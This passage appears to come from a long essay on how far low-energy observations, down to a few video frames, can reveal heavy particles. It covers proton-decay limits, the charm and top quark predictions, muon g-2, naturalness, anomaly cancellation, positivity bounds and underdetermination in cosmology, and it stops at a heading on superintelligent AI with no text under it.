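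A forbidden process is still rare. If it comes from a term of dimension 6, its amplitude is proportional to (E/M)² and its probability to (E/M)⁴, so the number of attempts needed to see it grows as (M/E)⁴, as does the number of measurements needed to detect a small shift in a reading. But an enormous number of attempts occur naturally in matter. A kilogram contains about 3 × 10²⁶ protons, and the natural timescale for a proton is ħ divided by its rest energy, or 7 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds. Counting one attempt per proton in each such interval gives about 10⁵⁸ attempts a year, each with an energy of about 1 GeV, compared with 2 eV for visible light.

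### Staying alive as evidence

Some proposed theories contain heavy particles that turn quarks into electrons or similar particles. A proton could then decay, for example into a positron and a pion. The *DUSEL Theory White Paper* (2008), which makes the case for underground experiments, gives the approximate lifetime as M⁴/m_p⁵, where m_p is the proton's mass. With ordinary units and the strength α_X of the new force put back in, this becomes

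lifetime ≈ (7 × 10⁻²⁵ s) × (M/m_p)⁴ / α_X²

In many such theories α_X is about 1/40. The formula leaves out numerical factors, but the lifetime depends on the fourth power of M, so an error of a factor of 10,000 in the lifetime changes M by only a factor of 10.

If protons lived for 10¹⁶ years on average, almost a million times the age of the universe, about 73,000 of the 2.3 × 10²⁸ protons in a 70 kg person would decay every second. Each decay would release 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, for a total of 5 joules per kilogram of body mass per year. Even if two thirds of that energy escaped from the body, the annual dose would be about 700 times the natural background. By the formula, this lifetime corresponds to an M of about 10¹¹ GeV. The fact that people survive in reasonable health is therefore evidence against particles of this kind up to a billion times heavier than the W boson.

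The *DUSEL Theory White Paper* makes the stronger claim that the existence of life implies a lifetime above 10¹⁸ years. This seems to go too far, because at 10¹⁸ years the dose would be at most 0.05 joules per kilogram a year, about the legal limit for radiation workers in the United States.

Davoudiasl and Denton (2024), in *How fast can protons decay?*, collected other evidence that requires no proton-decay detector. Decaying protons would heat the Earth, for instance, and melt its solid inner core. With α_X set to 1/40, the formula turns each lifetime into a mass:

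| Evidence | Proton lifetime in years | Mass M excluded up to |
|---|---|---|
| Matter has survived since the Big Bang | more than 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁹ GeV |
| People survive the radiation from their own protons | more than 10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ GeV |
| The Earth's inner core is solid | more than 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹¹ GeV |
| Natural gas contains very little carbon-14 | more than 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10¹¹ GeV |
| Super-Kamiokande saw no clear decays | more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁵ GeV |

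According to Nath and Fileviez Pérez's *Proton Stability in Grand Unified Theories, in Strings and in Branes*, Maurice Goldhaber proposed the first experimental test of proton stability in 1954. The current limit comes from Super-Kamiokande, a huge tank of pure water under a Japanese mountain. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2020) reports on 22 years of data, equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for a year. If protons lived for 2.4 × 10³⁴ years and always decayed into a positron and a neutral pion, about six would have decayed in that water, and the detector would probably have detected two or three. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (2026) looked for decays that produce two pions and found one candidate for each, no more than expected from neutrinos created in the atmosphere.

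Super-Kamiokande's limit on the proton's lifetime is more than 10¹⁸ times stronger than the limit implied by our being alive. Because the lifetime grows as the fourth power of the new particle's mass, this extends the range of excluded masses by a factor of only 40,000. The excluded range is getting close to the masses where some theorists expect new particles. Nath and Fileviez Pérez point out that in the simplest supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model, the strengths of three of the forces become equal at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV. For a particle of that mass, the formula gives a lifetime of almost 10³⁷ years, although supersymmetry can also allow faster decays.

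Even three frames of video contain some of this evidence. If protons lived for only 10¹⁴ years, decays in the ground and nearby objects would send very roughly ten charged particles through a phone's sensor during each frame, leaving faint specks in the dark parts of the raw image. Frames without specks would be evidence against these particles up to about 4 × 10¹⁰ GeV. To draw this conclusion, the reasoner would have to know that apples and soil contain protons, how much energy a proton can release and how the sensor responds.

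These limits apply only to particles that make protons decay, so they don't rule out a particle a thousand times lighter that has no such effect. The observations also constrain only a combination of M and α_X, and the resulting limit on M depends on how the new force mixes quarks with other particles. *How Long Could We Live?* assumes the mixing that makes protons last longest and finds a minimum mass of about 7 × 10¹³ GeV from early-2000s data, dozens of times lower than the simple formula gives. Davoudiasl and Denton add that laboratory limits might hold only here and now, because in their models protons could have decayed some 10¹⁵ times faster on Earth in the relatively recent past.

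### Sunlight and the weak force

Sunlight depends on a rule that a known heavy particle breaks. The Sun gets its energy by turning hydrogen into helium, and the first step is

proton + proton → deuteron + positron + neutrino

When two protons fuse into a deuteron, which consists of a proton and a neutron, one of them has to become a neutron. The electric and strong forces never cause this change, but the weak force can, through the W boson. A typical particle in the Sun's core has an energy of about 1.3 keV, some 60 million times less than the W boson's rest energy, so the reaction is extremely slow, and an average proton in the core takes around ten billion years to react. A kilogram of the Sun produces several thousand times less power than a kilogram of a living person.

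We can infer little about the weak force from the Sun's brightness, which depends mainly on how quickly heat leaks out through the Sun's outer layers. If the weak force were weaker, the core would contract and heat up until fusion again replaced the lost energy. In 1924, before anyone knew what powers stars, Arthur Eddington worked out how a star's brightness depends on its mass.

The Sun's age is more informative. Burning a chemical fuel could have kept it shining for only a few thousand years and slow contraction for about 30 million, while rocks on Earth are billions of years old. An observer who knew this, as well as about nuclei and that the Sun is mostly hydrogen, could conclude that something turns protons into neutrons. With a good model of the Sun, they could also estimate Fermi's constant. *Bottoms Up* (Bechtle, Chall and colleagues, 2022), a philosophical study of effective theories,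 notes that Fermi's theory stops giving sensible probabilities at about 300 GeV. The observer would then know that something new must appear by that energy, but not what it is.

### Neutrino mass

The relevant and marginal terms of the Standard Model leave neutrinos without mass. The least suppressed irrelevant term has dimension 5, and there is only one kind of it. It gives neutrinos a mass of

m ≈ c × (246 GeV)² / Λ

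where 246 GeV is the strength of the Higgs field in empty space, Λ is the energy scale of the new physics, and c is an unknown number (here not the speed of light). Since this effect falls as 1/Λ and not 1/Λ², it is one of the best places to look for very high scales.

In 1998 Super-Kamiokande found that neutrinos change from one kind to another as they travel, which requires them to have different masses. At least one neutrino must have a mass of 0.05 eV or more. If c is about 1, a mass of 0.05 eV gives a Λ of about 10¹⁵ GeV.

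The effect is detectable because it accumulates with distance, much as the shift in Mercury's orbit accumulates over time. A 1 GeV neutrino has to travel about 500 km before the change is complete. Neutrinos that arrive through the Earth from the other side travel much farther than that, but an ordinary camera can't detect them.

The value of Λ is much less certain than the existence of neutrino masses. The number corresponding to c for the electron's mass is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so c may not be close to 1. If c were 10⁻¹², Λ would be about 1,000 GeV, within reach of colliders. Neutrinos could also get their masses as electrons do, through light partner particles that hardly interact with anything, in which case no high scale would be needed. Physicists are looking for a rare kind of nuclear decay that would support the explanation involving Λ, but they have not yet found it.

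### The charm quark from kaons

Physicists have occasionally inferred a heavy particle's mass before producing the particle. Neutral kaons are short-lived particles that contain a strange quark or its antiparticle. A neutral kaon can turn into its antiparticle and back by exchanging two W bosons. As a result, there are two kinds of neutral kaon, whose masses differ by 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ eV, or 7 parts in 10¹⁵. Physicists can measure this difference because it makes kaons oscillate between particle and antiparticle about 840 million times per second.

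With only the three quarks known in the 1960s, the difference should have been thousands of times larger. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed that a fourth quark, charm, cancels most of the effect. The cancellation would be perfect if the charm and up quarks had equal masses. Since the up quark is very light, what remains depends on the charm quark's mass:

Δm/m ≈ G_F² f² sin²θ cos²θ m_c² / (6π²)

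Here Δm/m is the relative difference between the kaons' masses, G_F is Fermi's constant, and f (0.156 GeV) and sin θ (0.225) are constants measured in other decays. Solving for m_c gives about 1.6 GeV. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee published a similar estimate, about 1.5 GeV, in 1974. That November, two teams announced the discovery of a 3.1 GeV particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark.

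This is one of the best examples of inferring a particle from its indirect effects, and it shows how much such an inference requires. Gaillard and Lee had an accurate measurement of kaons produced in accelerators, and a theory that already included the charm quark and specified its interactions. Only the quark's mass was unknown, and it turned out to be just three times the kaon's. They were also fortunate that the top quark, then unknown, contributes little to this quantity.

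### The muon's magnetism

The most famous recent search for unknown particles through a precise measurement involved the muon, which behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called g describes the magnet's strength. Without particles in loops, g would be exactly 2, so physicists measure the anomaly

a = (g − 2) / 2

which is about 0.00117. Every particle that can appear in the loops contributes to it. In most theories, a new particle of mass M contributes in proportion to m²/M², where m is the mass of the particle whose magnetism one measures. The muon is therefore about 43,000 times more sensitive to new heavy particles than the electron.

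An experiment at Brookhaven, completed in the early 2000s, measured the muon's magnetic anomaly, a, and its result eventually differed from the prediction by about 3.5 standard deviations. Physicists repeated the experiment at Fermilab. They sent muons around a magnetic ring with a radius of 7.1 metres and measured how much faster the muons' spins turned than their direction of travel. The spins gained a full turn about 229,000 times per second, a rate proportional to a. Physicists outside the team kept the exact frequency of the experiment's clock secret until the analysis was complete, so that the team could not steer it towards an expected answer.

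Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, reported the final value as 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. It agrees with Brookhaven's, but the prediction has changed. In units of 10⁻¹¹, the numbers are:

| | Anomaly a | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Measured (world average) | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |
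| Predicted in 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Predicted in 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |

The measurement differs from the 2020 prediction by more than five standard deviations and from the 2025 prediction by 0.6. Almost all of the change between the predictions comes from the contribution of hadron loops. Theorists inferred this contribution from collisions between electrons and positrons for the 2020 prediction, and from lattice calculations, which solve the theory of quarks and gluons numerically on a grid of points, for the 2025 prediction. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the main hadronic contribution as 6,931 from the collision data and 7,132 from the lattice calculations.

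*Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) concludes that the gap between the measured and predicted muon magnetic moment, one of the most prominent signs of physics beyond the Standard Model, has disappeared. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) describes the agreement between prediction and measurement as a test of the Standard Model to 0.31 parts per million. But the two methods of calculating the hadronic contribution, one using lattice QCD and the other using collision data, still disagree. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) found a difference of 4.6 standard deviations in a smaller hadronic contribution when they left out a recent set of collision data that conflicts with older sets. In *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon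 Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) call the measurement fully compatible with the 2025 prediction but want this conflict resolved before drawing a firm conclusion.

Known heavy particles do affect the muon. The W, Z and Higgs bosons together contribute about 154 of the table's units, ten times the experimental uncertainty. A new particle whose interaction with muons had a strength of about 1 would probably have been noticeable at masses up to a few hundred GeV. However, the experiment measures only the sum of all contributions. Someone who did not know about the W and Z bosons would see an excess of 154 and could attribute it to many other possible particles.

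The 2020 prediction was probably wrong because physicists could not yet calculate the hadronic loops accurately enough and had to rely on collision data. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and accurate values for the strong force's strength and the quark masses could have calculated the loops without that data. It might then never have suspected a new particle, though it would still have needed the ring to check its prediction.

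### Working backwards to the particles

Since no collider has produced a particle from beyond the Standard Model, many physicists now describe possible deviations without choosing a theory. The Standard Model effective field theory adds to the Standard Model every irrelevant term that its fields and symmetries allow:

new theory = Standard Model + Σ (Cᵢ/Λ²) × (terms of dimension 6) + Σ (Cⱼ/Λ⁴) × (terms of dimension 8) + …

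Terms of odd dimension are left out here, including the single kind of dimension-5 term, which gives neutrinos mass. Each C is a coefficient to measure. Dimension 6 has 2,499 of these coefficients, not counting those for terms that let protons decay, and dimension 8 has tens of thousands. Bechtle and colleagues found that, among papers on the Higgs boson and possible extensions of its theory, the share using effective theories rose from 3.6% in 2010 to more than 23% in 2019.

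Calculating the coefficients from a known list of heavy particles is routine. Going from the coefficients to the particles is called the inverse problem, and it runs into the same ambiguity that arises when several heavy particles carry one force. Zhang (2021), in *SMEFTs living on the edge*, gives an example in which two kinds of heavy particle affect how electrons of one handedness scatter off each other. A vector particle (spin 1) with mass M₁ and coupling g₁ and a scalar particle (spin 0) with mass M₂ and coupling g₂ contribute with opposite signs at dimension 6:

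C₆/Λ² = −g₁²/(2M₁²) + g₂²/(2M₂²)

At dimension 8, both contributions have the same sign:

−C₈/Λ⁴ = g₁²/(2M₁⁴) + g₂²/M₂⁴

Three possible sets of particles, with masses in TeV (thousands of GeV), show what this means:

| Heavy particles | C₆/Λ² | −C₈/Λ⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Vector with mass 1 and g₁² = 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vector with mass 3 and g₁² = 9 | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| Vector with mass 2 and g₁² = 8, and scalar with mass 2 and g₂² = 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

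Measuring the first coefficient cannot distinguish between the three rows. Measuring the second rules out the middle row but not the last, even though the last differs from the first in both the number of particles and their masses.

Physicists have made the inverse problem more manageable, but the ambiguity remains. In *Mapping the SMEFT to discoverable models*, Cepedello, Esser and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure that, within stated assumptions, lists every theory that can produce a given group of terms. *The automation of SMEFT-Assisted Constraints on UV-Complete Models* (2023) identifies the combinations of couplings and masses that data can constrain, so that researchers don't try to extract those it can't.

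Producing a new particle directly might not reveal what it is either. Bechtle and colleagues give the example of a collision that yields top quarks and something invisible. The source could be a supersymmetric partner of the top quark, a particle that turns quarks into neutrinos, or dark matter that interacts preferentially with top quarks.

Zhang found one important exception. Because the dimension-8 contributions in the example cannot cancel, a C₈ of exactly zero would mean that neither heavy particle exists. More generally, the principles of quantum field theory imply that certain combinations of dimension-8 coefficients cannot be negative. The closer the measured values are to the edge of the permitted range, the fewer sets of particles can explain them. But dimension-8 terms are very hard to measure, and because every measurement has an error, a result consistent with zero would still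 allow any particle with a small enough g²/M⁴.

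## Exceptions to decoupling, and whether theory can replace missing data

With unlimited time to think but no collider, an ideal reasoner could still search for heavy particles whose effects do not fade as their mass grows. It could also reject inconsistent theories without measuring anything. Physicists have used both methods successfully, though always alongside good data.

### Particles that get their mass from the Higgs field

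The effects of a heavy particle normally fade as g²/M², on the assumption that its coupling g stays the same while its mass M grows. The assumption fails for particles that get their mass from the Higgs field. Their mass is

m = y × 174 GeV

where y is the strength of their coupling to that field. A particle of this kind can be twice as heavy only if it couples twice as strongly, so y²/m² never changes. *Non-decoupling, triviality and the ρ parameter* explains that the decoupling theorem does not apply in this situation and that some effects even grow with the mass.

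The best-known case is the top quark. Physicists use ρ for the strength of weak processes that exchange a Z boson relative to those that exchange a W boson. Without loops, ρ is exactly 1 in the Standard Model. Because the top quark is so much heavier than its partner, the bottom quark, loops of the two change this to

ρ − 1 ≈ 3G_F m_t² / (8√2 π²) ≈ 0.0093

according to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026). The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP) could not produce top quarks. Physicists nevertheless predicted the top's mass from LEP's measurements several years before Fermilab discovered the particle in 1995, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Advanced information* (1999) recounts. *Ten Lectures on the ElectroWeak Interactions* (2007) puts the accuracy of the estimate in the early 1990s at about 30%. Since the shift grows as the square of the mass, that meant measuring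 ρ to roughly half a percent. The indirect value is now 175.2 ± 1.8 GeV, and the direct one is 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV.

The prediction relied on a lot of prior knowledge. *The Top Quark, QCD, and New Physics* lists three precisely measured inputs: the strength of the electric force, Fermi's constant and the mass of the Z boson. Physicists also had a theory that already contained the top quark. Without that theory, they could have attributed the shift in ρ to any other pair of particles with unequal masses, since each such pair shifts ρ in the same way.

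Physicists can use the same method to exclude particles that nobody has produced. At the Large Hadron Collider, most Higgs bosons form when two gluons merge through a loop of top quarks. If there were a fourth family of quarks and leptons like the known three, each of its two heavy quarks would contribute about as much as the top does, whatever their masses. The amplitude would triple, so Higgs bosons would be about nine times as common. Physicists have not observed this increase at the collider.

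But the exception covers only a limited range of masses. Calculations break down if y is much larger than about 5, so no particle can get a mass far above 1,000 GeV in this way. The exception also barely helps someone learn about heavy particles by watching an apple. The top quark changes part of the weak force's tiny contribution to hydrogen's energy levels by about 1%. The resulting shift is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the total. It would not shrink if the top quark were heavier, but it is tiny because the W and Z bosons are heavy.

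### The Higgs mass and the energy of empty space

Two low-energy numbers seem to depend strongly on physics at very high energies. One is the mass of the Higgs boson, because averaging out short waves adds a contribution proportional to the square of the cutoff. If the Standard Model held all the way up to the Planck energy, two huge contributions would have to cancel to about one part in 10³⁴ to leave a mass of 125 GeV. Franklin (2018), in *Whence the Effectiveness of Effective Field Theories?*, quotes a similar calculation, in which changing the 20th decimal place of a mass parameter at 10¹⁹ GeV changes its value at 10⁵ GeV by a factor of 10⁸.

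The other number is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. Astronomers infer its value from the accelerating expansion of the universe. It corresponds to about 6 × 10⁻²⁷ kg per cubic metre, the mass of three to four hydrogen atoms. In particle physicists' units, it is the fourth power of an energy of 0.0023 eV. An estimate based on the Planck energy is too large by a factor of about 10¹²³.

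In this one case, everyday observation constrains a quantity at the edge of known physics. The energy of empty space pushes things apart. If its density were more than half the Earth's average density, or about 2,800 kg per cubic metre, the push would overcome gravity and the planet would fly apart. Given general relativity, the Earth's existence therefore rules out the Planck-scale estimate, which exceeds this limit by a factor of about 10⁹³. But this doesn't explain why the estimate fails. Different contributions might cancel, or the energy of quantum fields might not gravitate in the expected way.

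An ideal reasoner that used these numbers to work out where new physics begins would have made two confident and wrong predictions. Koberinski describes the method in *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics*. A relevant term should be roughly a power of the cutoff, so measuring the term should reveal the cutoff even if all irrelevant terms are too small to see. A related estimate for Fermi's theory correctly places new physics near the masses of the W and Z bosons. By the same reasoning, the Higgs mass suggests new physics within easy reach of the Large Hadron Collider, which has found none. The cosmological constant suggests new physics at 0.0023 eV, or a length of about 0.09 millimetres, but physicists have tested gravity at shorter distances without finding anything unusual.

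### What naturalness asks for

Physicists call a theory natural if its low-energy constants do not depend on finely adjusting its high-energy ones. Williams (2018), in *Two Notions of Naturalness*, argues that they use the word for two different ideas. One is autonomy of scales, the expectation that low-energy quantities are not very sensitive to high-energy details. The other is the statistical idea that a constant is natural if its value is likely under some probability distribution over possible theories.

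Williams thinks that effective field theory gives the autonomy of scales some support, but less than many physicists assume. The decoupling theorem places no limit on how much heavy particles can shift the low-energy constants. An unnatural theory, in which these constants depend sensitively on high-energy physics, is therefore consistent with the theorem but conflicts with the broader idea that scales are independent.

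The expectation has a mixed record. Williams lists three cases in which physicists made, or could have made, a correct prediction from it: the positron, the mass of the ρ meson, and the mass of the charm quark. The positron is the most interesting for a reasoner with little data. In classical physics, the energy of the electron's own electric field exceeds its rest energy if the electron is smaller than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, so something new should appear below about 70 MeV. The positron appears in that range, and quantum theory with positrons removes most of the excess energy. But in 1971 Wilson used a similar argument to reject models in which particles without spin carry the weak force, because no symmetry keeps the masses of such particles small. The Higgs boson has no spin, and no known symmetry keeps its mass small. Wilson later wrote that the claim that such small masses are unnatural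 "makes no sense" to someone who knows the history of physics.

Franklin asks why effective theories work even when they are unnatural, and answers by distinguishing two kinds of independence. A theory is independent of *microstates* if it works however the small-scale parts are arranged, and independent of *microlaws* if it would stay the same even if the small-scale laws were different. We can predict how a rubber ball bounces without knowing what its molecules are doing, but we can't predict how a bag of balls and tacks bounces without knowing how its contents are arranged. Useful predictions require independence of microstates, and unnatural theories have it, since the high-energy constants are the same in every experiment.

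The second kind matters more for inference. A low-energy theory that is independent of microlaws reveals little about them, but one that depends on them may, as Franklin points out, "strongly constrain" high-energy theories that nobody has discovered yet. An ideal reasoner could therefore learn more about the microlaws in an unnatural world.

### Fine-tuning as Fisher information

We can make this idea quantitative. Halverson, Harvey and Nee (2026), in *Naturalness and Fisher Information*, propose measuring fine-tuning with Fisher information, the same quantity that limits how well data can determine a parameter. For one observable X and one high-energy parameter θ, their measure is

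F = (∂X/∂θ)²

A large eigenvalue of the matrix F means that some combination of parameters is fine-tuned. F differs from ordinary Fisher information only in that Halverson and colleagues remove the measurement error. Otherwise, a constant could look fine-tuned just because someone had measured it very precisely.

Their main example has a light particle h and a heavy field with strength v. At low energies, the mass of h is

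m_h = v × √(γ − κ)

where γ and κ are two constants of the high-energy theory. The large eigenvalue is about v²/(2m_h²). For a mass of 125 GeV and a v of 10¹⁶ GeV, that is 3 × 10²⁷. Someone who knew v and measured m_h to 1% would know γ − κ to within about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, which is an extraordinary amount of information about physics at 10¹⁶ GeV.

However, the measurement gives only the difference γ − κ, not γ or κ separately. Two of the matrix's four eigenvalues are zero because the model has four parameters and only two observables. The observer also has to know v already, because a mass of 125 GeV is compatible with any larger v, given a suitable γ − κ. Sensitivity to high energies is therefore much more useful for determining the constants of the right theory once one has it than for finding that theory.

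Another of their examples shows the same contrast between relevant and irrelevant parameters as the magnets. The electron's coupling to the Higgs field changes so slowly that F is only 1.48 between 10¹⁹ GeV and 91 GeV, so a small electron mass needs no fine-tuning.

Every such measure has the weakness that its value depends on which parameters we use to describe a theory. The strong force is an example. The energy at which it becomes strong depends exponentially on its coupling α₃ at high energies. If α₃ is 0.02 at those energies, F is about five million, but if we describe the same theory with a number proportional to 1/α₃, F is exactly 1. Halverson and colleagues conclude that naturalness is a property of a model together with a prior over its parameters, so we can't use it to avoid choosing a prior.

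### Links between the shortest and longest distances

Some physicists suspect that decoupling itself fails once gravity matters. Andrew Cohen, David Kaplan and Ann Nelson made a well-known proposal of this kind in 1999. A region of size L can hold only a limited amount of energy before it collapses into a black hole, so they suggested that an effective theory of the region should exclude states with more energy than that. In units where ħ and c equal 1, the cutoff can then be at most about

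Λ ≈ √(Planck energy / L)

For a region as large as the visible universe, this gives about 0.004 eV, close to the 0.0023 eV that corresponds to the cosmological constant. For a box one metre across, it gives about 50 GeV. (Colliders reach higher energies, but their collisions take place in much smaller regions.)

If the proposal is right, physics at the largest distances carries information about how many high-energy states exist. But no experiment has confirmed such a link, and the clue comes from the expansion of the universe, which a video of an apple doesn't show.

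### Charges that have to cancel

Some theories look acceptable until one calculates their loops. A symmetry of the original equations can fail once loops are included, and physicists call this failure an anomaly. If a force depends on the symmetry, the theory no longer gives probabilities that add up to one. The weak force is vulnerable because it acts only on left-handed particles. In the Standard Model, its anomaly cancels if the electric charges of the particles it acts on add up to zero. For the lightest family, they do:

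3 × (2/3 − 1/3) + (0 − 1) = 0

The first bracket contains the up and down quarks, each of which comes in three varieties called colours. The second contains the neutrino and the electron.

This condition does not involve masses, so a very heavy particle counts as much as a light one. After physicists discovered the tau in 1975 and the bottom quark in 1977, theorists could argue that a quark of charge 2/3 was missing from the third family. They were right, but they could not tell from this argument that the top quark would be about 40 times heavier than the bottom quark. Nor can the condition be used to show that the list of particles is complete, because a whole additional family adds zero to the sum, as does any particle whose left-handed and right-handed forms have the same charges.

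One relevant fact about everyday matter is that it is electrically neutral. In a Standard Model with one family and no right-handed neutrinos, the anomaly conditions explain this by forcing the proton and the electron to have opposite charges. Inferring the particles from this neutrality is much harder, because many other sets of particles would also make neutral matter. To see that the weak force needs anomaly cancellation, one has to know that it distinguishes left from right. Chien-Shiung Wu's team discovered this in 1956–57 by observing radioactive cobalt decay in a magnetic field near absolute zero, and no ordinary video would show it.

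The number of colours illustrates how theory and data depend on each other. A neutral pion decays into two photons at a rate proportional to

[N × (Q_u² − Q_d²)]²

where N is the number of colours and Q_u and Q_d are the charges of the up and down quarks. With charges of 2/3 and −1/3, three colours give the measured rate and one colour gives a ninth of it. Textbooks often present this as evidence for three colours. But as Oliver Bär and Uwe-Jens Wiese pointed out in 2001, the charges in a consistent theory depend on N. Anomaly cancellation requires Q_u + Q_d to equal 1/N, and Q_u − Q_d is always 1, so the expression in brackets equals 1 for every N. A reasoner that worked out the charges from consistency could not count the colours from this decay. It would have to measure the charges independently.

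### Signs that causality fixes

A different kind of consistency argument uses causality, the principle that no signal travels faster than light. Arguments of this kind give *positivity bounds*, such as Zhang's result that certain dimension-8 coefficients cannot be negative.

The simplest case is a massless particle whose interactions are so restricted by symmetry that two of them scatter with an amplitude proportional to the fourth power of the energy. If they barely change direction, the amplitude at low energy E is

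amplitude ≈ a E⁴

Causality links the coefficient a to what happens at all higher energies:

a = (2/π) × ∫ σ(s)/s² ds

Here s is the square of the collision energy and σ(s) is the effective area that the two particles present to each other at that energy. An area can't be negative, so a can't be negative either. For example, if the particles interact by exchanging a heavy spinless particle of mass M with coupling g, then a is 2g²/M⁴ (for a suitable definition of g), which is positive whether g is positive or negative.

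Loops of electrons let photons scatter off each other, so light travels slightly slower through a magnetic field than through empty space. If this interaction had the opposite sign, light would travel faster. Experimenters have not yet detected the slowdown because quantum theory predicts that it is less than one part in 10²³, even in a strong field of one tesla.

A bound on the sign of *a* gives the reasoner very little information, only one bit if it had considered both signs equally likely. The bound does not determine the size of *a* or the number and type of heavy particles that contribute to it. The derivation also assumes quantum mechanics, special relativity and an amplitude that grows more slowly than E⁴ at very high energies. Including gravity weakens the bound and may allow slightly negative values. A few frames might support some of these assumptions, but they could not provide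 a measurement of *a* to compare with the bound.

Consistency arguments can be much more powerful than this. For example, requiring a massless spin-2 particle to interact consistently leads to general relativity. But that argument fixes the leading term of the low-energy theory, where there are few options, and there are far more options for the high-energy theory.

### Choosing by simplicity

A supporter of the ideal reasoner could accept all of this and reply that the reasoner doesn't need data to choose among high-energy completions. With a prior like Solomonoff induction's, it could prefer the shortest completion that fits.

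Theory can best replace missing data if the true completion explains the constants of the Core Theory. Listing those constants to the precision physicists have achieved takes very roughly 300 bits. A completion that predicted all of them would make the list unnecessary, but it would shorten the total description only if it added fewer than about 300 bits. A correct theory that added 1,000 bits would still give a longer description than the Core Theory with its list of constants. The precision of that list also comes from a century of laboratory work. Someone who had only everyday footage would know far fewer digits and could justify only a much shorter addition.

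String theory makes the problem worse because its equations, which may have few or no adjustable constants, have an enormous number of solutions. These solutions, called vacua, differ in how the extra dimensions of space curl up, and each has its own particles and constants at low energy. An often-quoted estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, and in 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang calculated about 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰ for a single type of geometry. Picking out one vacuum from 10⁵⁰⁰ takes about 1,660 bits of information, more than five times as much as all the measured constants contain. If the constants varied evenly across the 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, about 10⁴¹⁰ vacua would match every measured constant. Nobody knows how many of those would also have the right particles.

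Williams explains why it is difficult for the reasoner even to say which kind of vacuum is most common. In the usual picture, an endlessly expanding universe produces every kind of vacuum infinitely often, so the fraction of each kind depends on the order in which one counts. The same thing happens with whole numbers. Half of them are odd if one counts 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but two thirds are odd if one counts 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on.

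The simplest theory can also turn out to be wrong in cases where the data are good. Many cosmologists think that a field without spin drove inflation, an extremely fast expansion of the universe in its first moments. The only known field of this kind that appears to be elementary is the Higgs field, so the simplest proposal is that the Higgs field drove inflation. According to Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, this version fails because it predicts variations in density many orders of magnitude larger than those astronomers observe. A version with an extra link between the Higgs field and gravity fits the observations well. Without those observations, someone would have had good reason to prefer the simpler version.

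### When better data would not help

Cosmologists already face a situation much like that of the ideal reasoner. Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025), in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, observe that the evidence about inflation consists of a few numbers, such as one describing how the strength of early density variations depends on their size. One catalogue of inflation models listed 118 candidates, and a later edition listed 283, many of which fit the evidence. It is now easy to generate more automatically.

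Ferreira and colleagues compare this to the study of atoms. In 1905 Einstein showed how to infer the size of water molecules from the jittering of tiny grains in water. More precise observations of the grains would have given a more precise size but would never have revealed the energy levels of atoms. Physicists needed spectral lines to find those. Cosmology has no equivalent of spectral lines for inflation, which probably happened at energies far beyond the reach of any conceivable accelerator.

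The philosopher J. Brian Pitts calls such cases permanent underdetermination. The rival theories make different predictions, but the differences can be as small as one likes. For example, no experiment could show that the photon has exactly zero mass, because a sufficiently small mass would always fit the same data. Wolf and Read find the same problem with dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Two popular types of model can agree as closely as one likes about everything astronomers can measure, yet the universe eventually collapses in only one of them.

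Wolf and Read consider several responses. For dark energy they favour adopting what the rival models have in common. If a field drives the expansion, it has barely changed so far, so for a wide range of models its energy is approximately

V = V₀ ± ½m²φ²

where φ is the field and V₀ and m are constants to measure. Like any effective theory, this leaves open which model is true. For inflation, a general effective theory helps less, because what happened when inflation ended depends on details that the theory leaves out.

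### What an effective theory entitles one to believe

Philosophers disagree about what this means for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true even about things we cannot see. Porter Williams and James Fraser defend effective realism, which Chen (2023) summarises in *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?*. Effective realists accept that current theories fail at high enough energies, but argue that we should still believe in the entities these theories describe at lower energies, such as electrons and protons, because a deeper theory would change little about them there. On this view, decoupling protects existing knowledge as well as limiting what we can learn. Wolf and Read side with effective realism.

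Laura Ruetsche doubts that decoupling is as general as it looks. As Koberinski reports her objection, effective realists can show that low-energy physics is insensitive to changes in the high-energy theory only if the renormalization group applies to that theory, and nobody can guarantee that it does. Koberinski goes further and argues that the Higgs mass and the cosmological constant are positive reasons to expect a successor theory to which it does not apply. This is a minority view based on two failures, both of which might still have an ordinary explanation.

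Chen, who is sympathetic to effective realism, raises a different problem for it. The effective theory of quantum gravity describes gravitons against a smooth background spacetime. That background is defined even at arbitrarily small distances, where the theory does not apply, so a realist cannot take it literally but would also find it hard to do without.

Ruetsche's objection is especially strong for an ideal reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis, since most of these don't involve quantum fields. Such a reasoner could not assume that its low-energy theory would be part of the deeper one. It could still trust the theory's predictions wherever it had tested them, because hypotheses that made different predictions there would already have lost most of their probability.

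## What the barrier implies for arguments about superintelligent AI

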